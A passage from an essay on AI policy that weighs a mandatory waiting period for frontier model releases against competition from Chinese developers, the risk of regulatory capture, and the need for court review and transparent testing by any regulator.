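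The conclusion depends on a few uncertain estimates, and on conditions that may not last. Anthropic says that new safeguards may have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. If so, Chinese developers would already be learning much less from released models, and holding back a release would slow them less. Chinese developers also seem closest to the Americans in coding, which matters most for automating AI research. The waiting period would bind American companies mainly during an intelligence explosion, when a rival without such a rule could gain ground fastest, though having far fewer chips might still hold that rival back. An American law could let legislators shorten the wait if evidence showed that a rival was accelerating, which would also give both countries a reason to negotiate.

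### Who would control the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected instead that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down, and that established companies would end up writing the rules to keep others out. In October 2025, the White House AI adviser David Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Anthropic's leaders believed what they said about the danger.

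Sincere people can still write rules that favour themselves, but the proposals differ in how far they would protect the leading companies. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would not affect a start-up until it caught up, and would give it more time to do so. Testing and auditing requirements are more likely to protect the leading companies, because a large company can pay for them much more easily than a small one. Exempting smaller companies would help, although a small company might also train a dangerous model.

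Popper's question about how to limit the damage bad rulers can do applies to regulators as much as to presidents. An agency that could block a model might delay a critic's company and approve a friend's, so courts need to be able to review its decisions, and outsiders need to see the tests it relied on.

American officials were already restricting AI releases without a pacing law. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to some versions after officials concluded that the model had similar capabilities. In Popper's terms, this was closer to direction by officials than to a framework of rules. Under a law with a published limit and a fixed waiting period, developers would know in advance what they had to do, and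 everyone else could see whether officials were treating companies alike.
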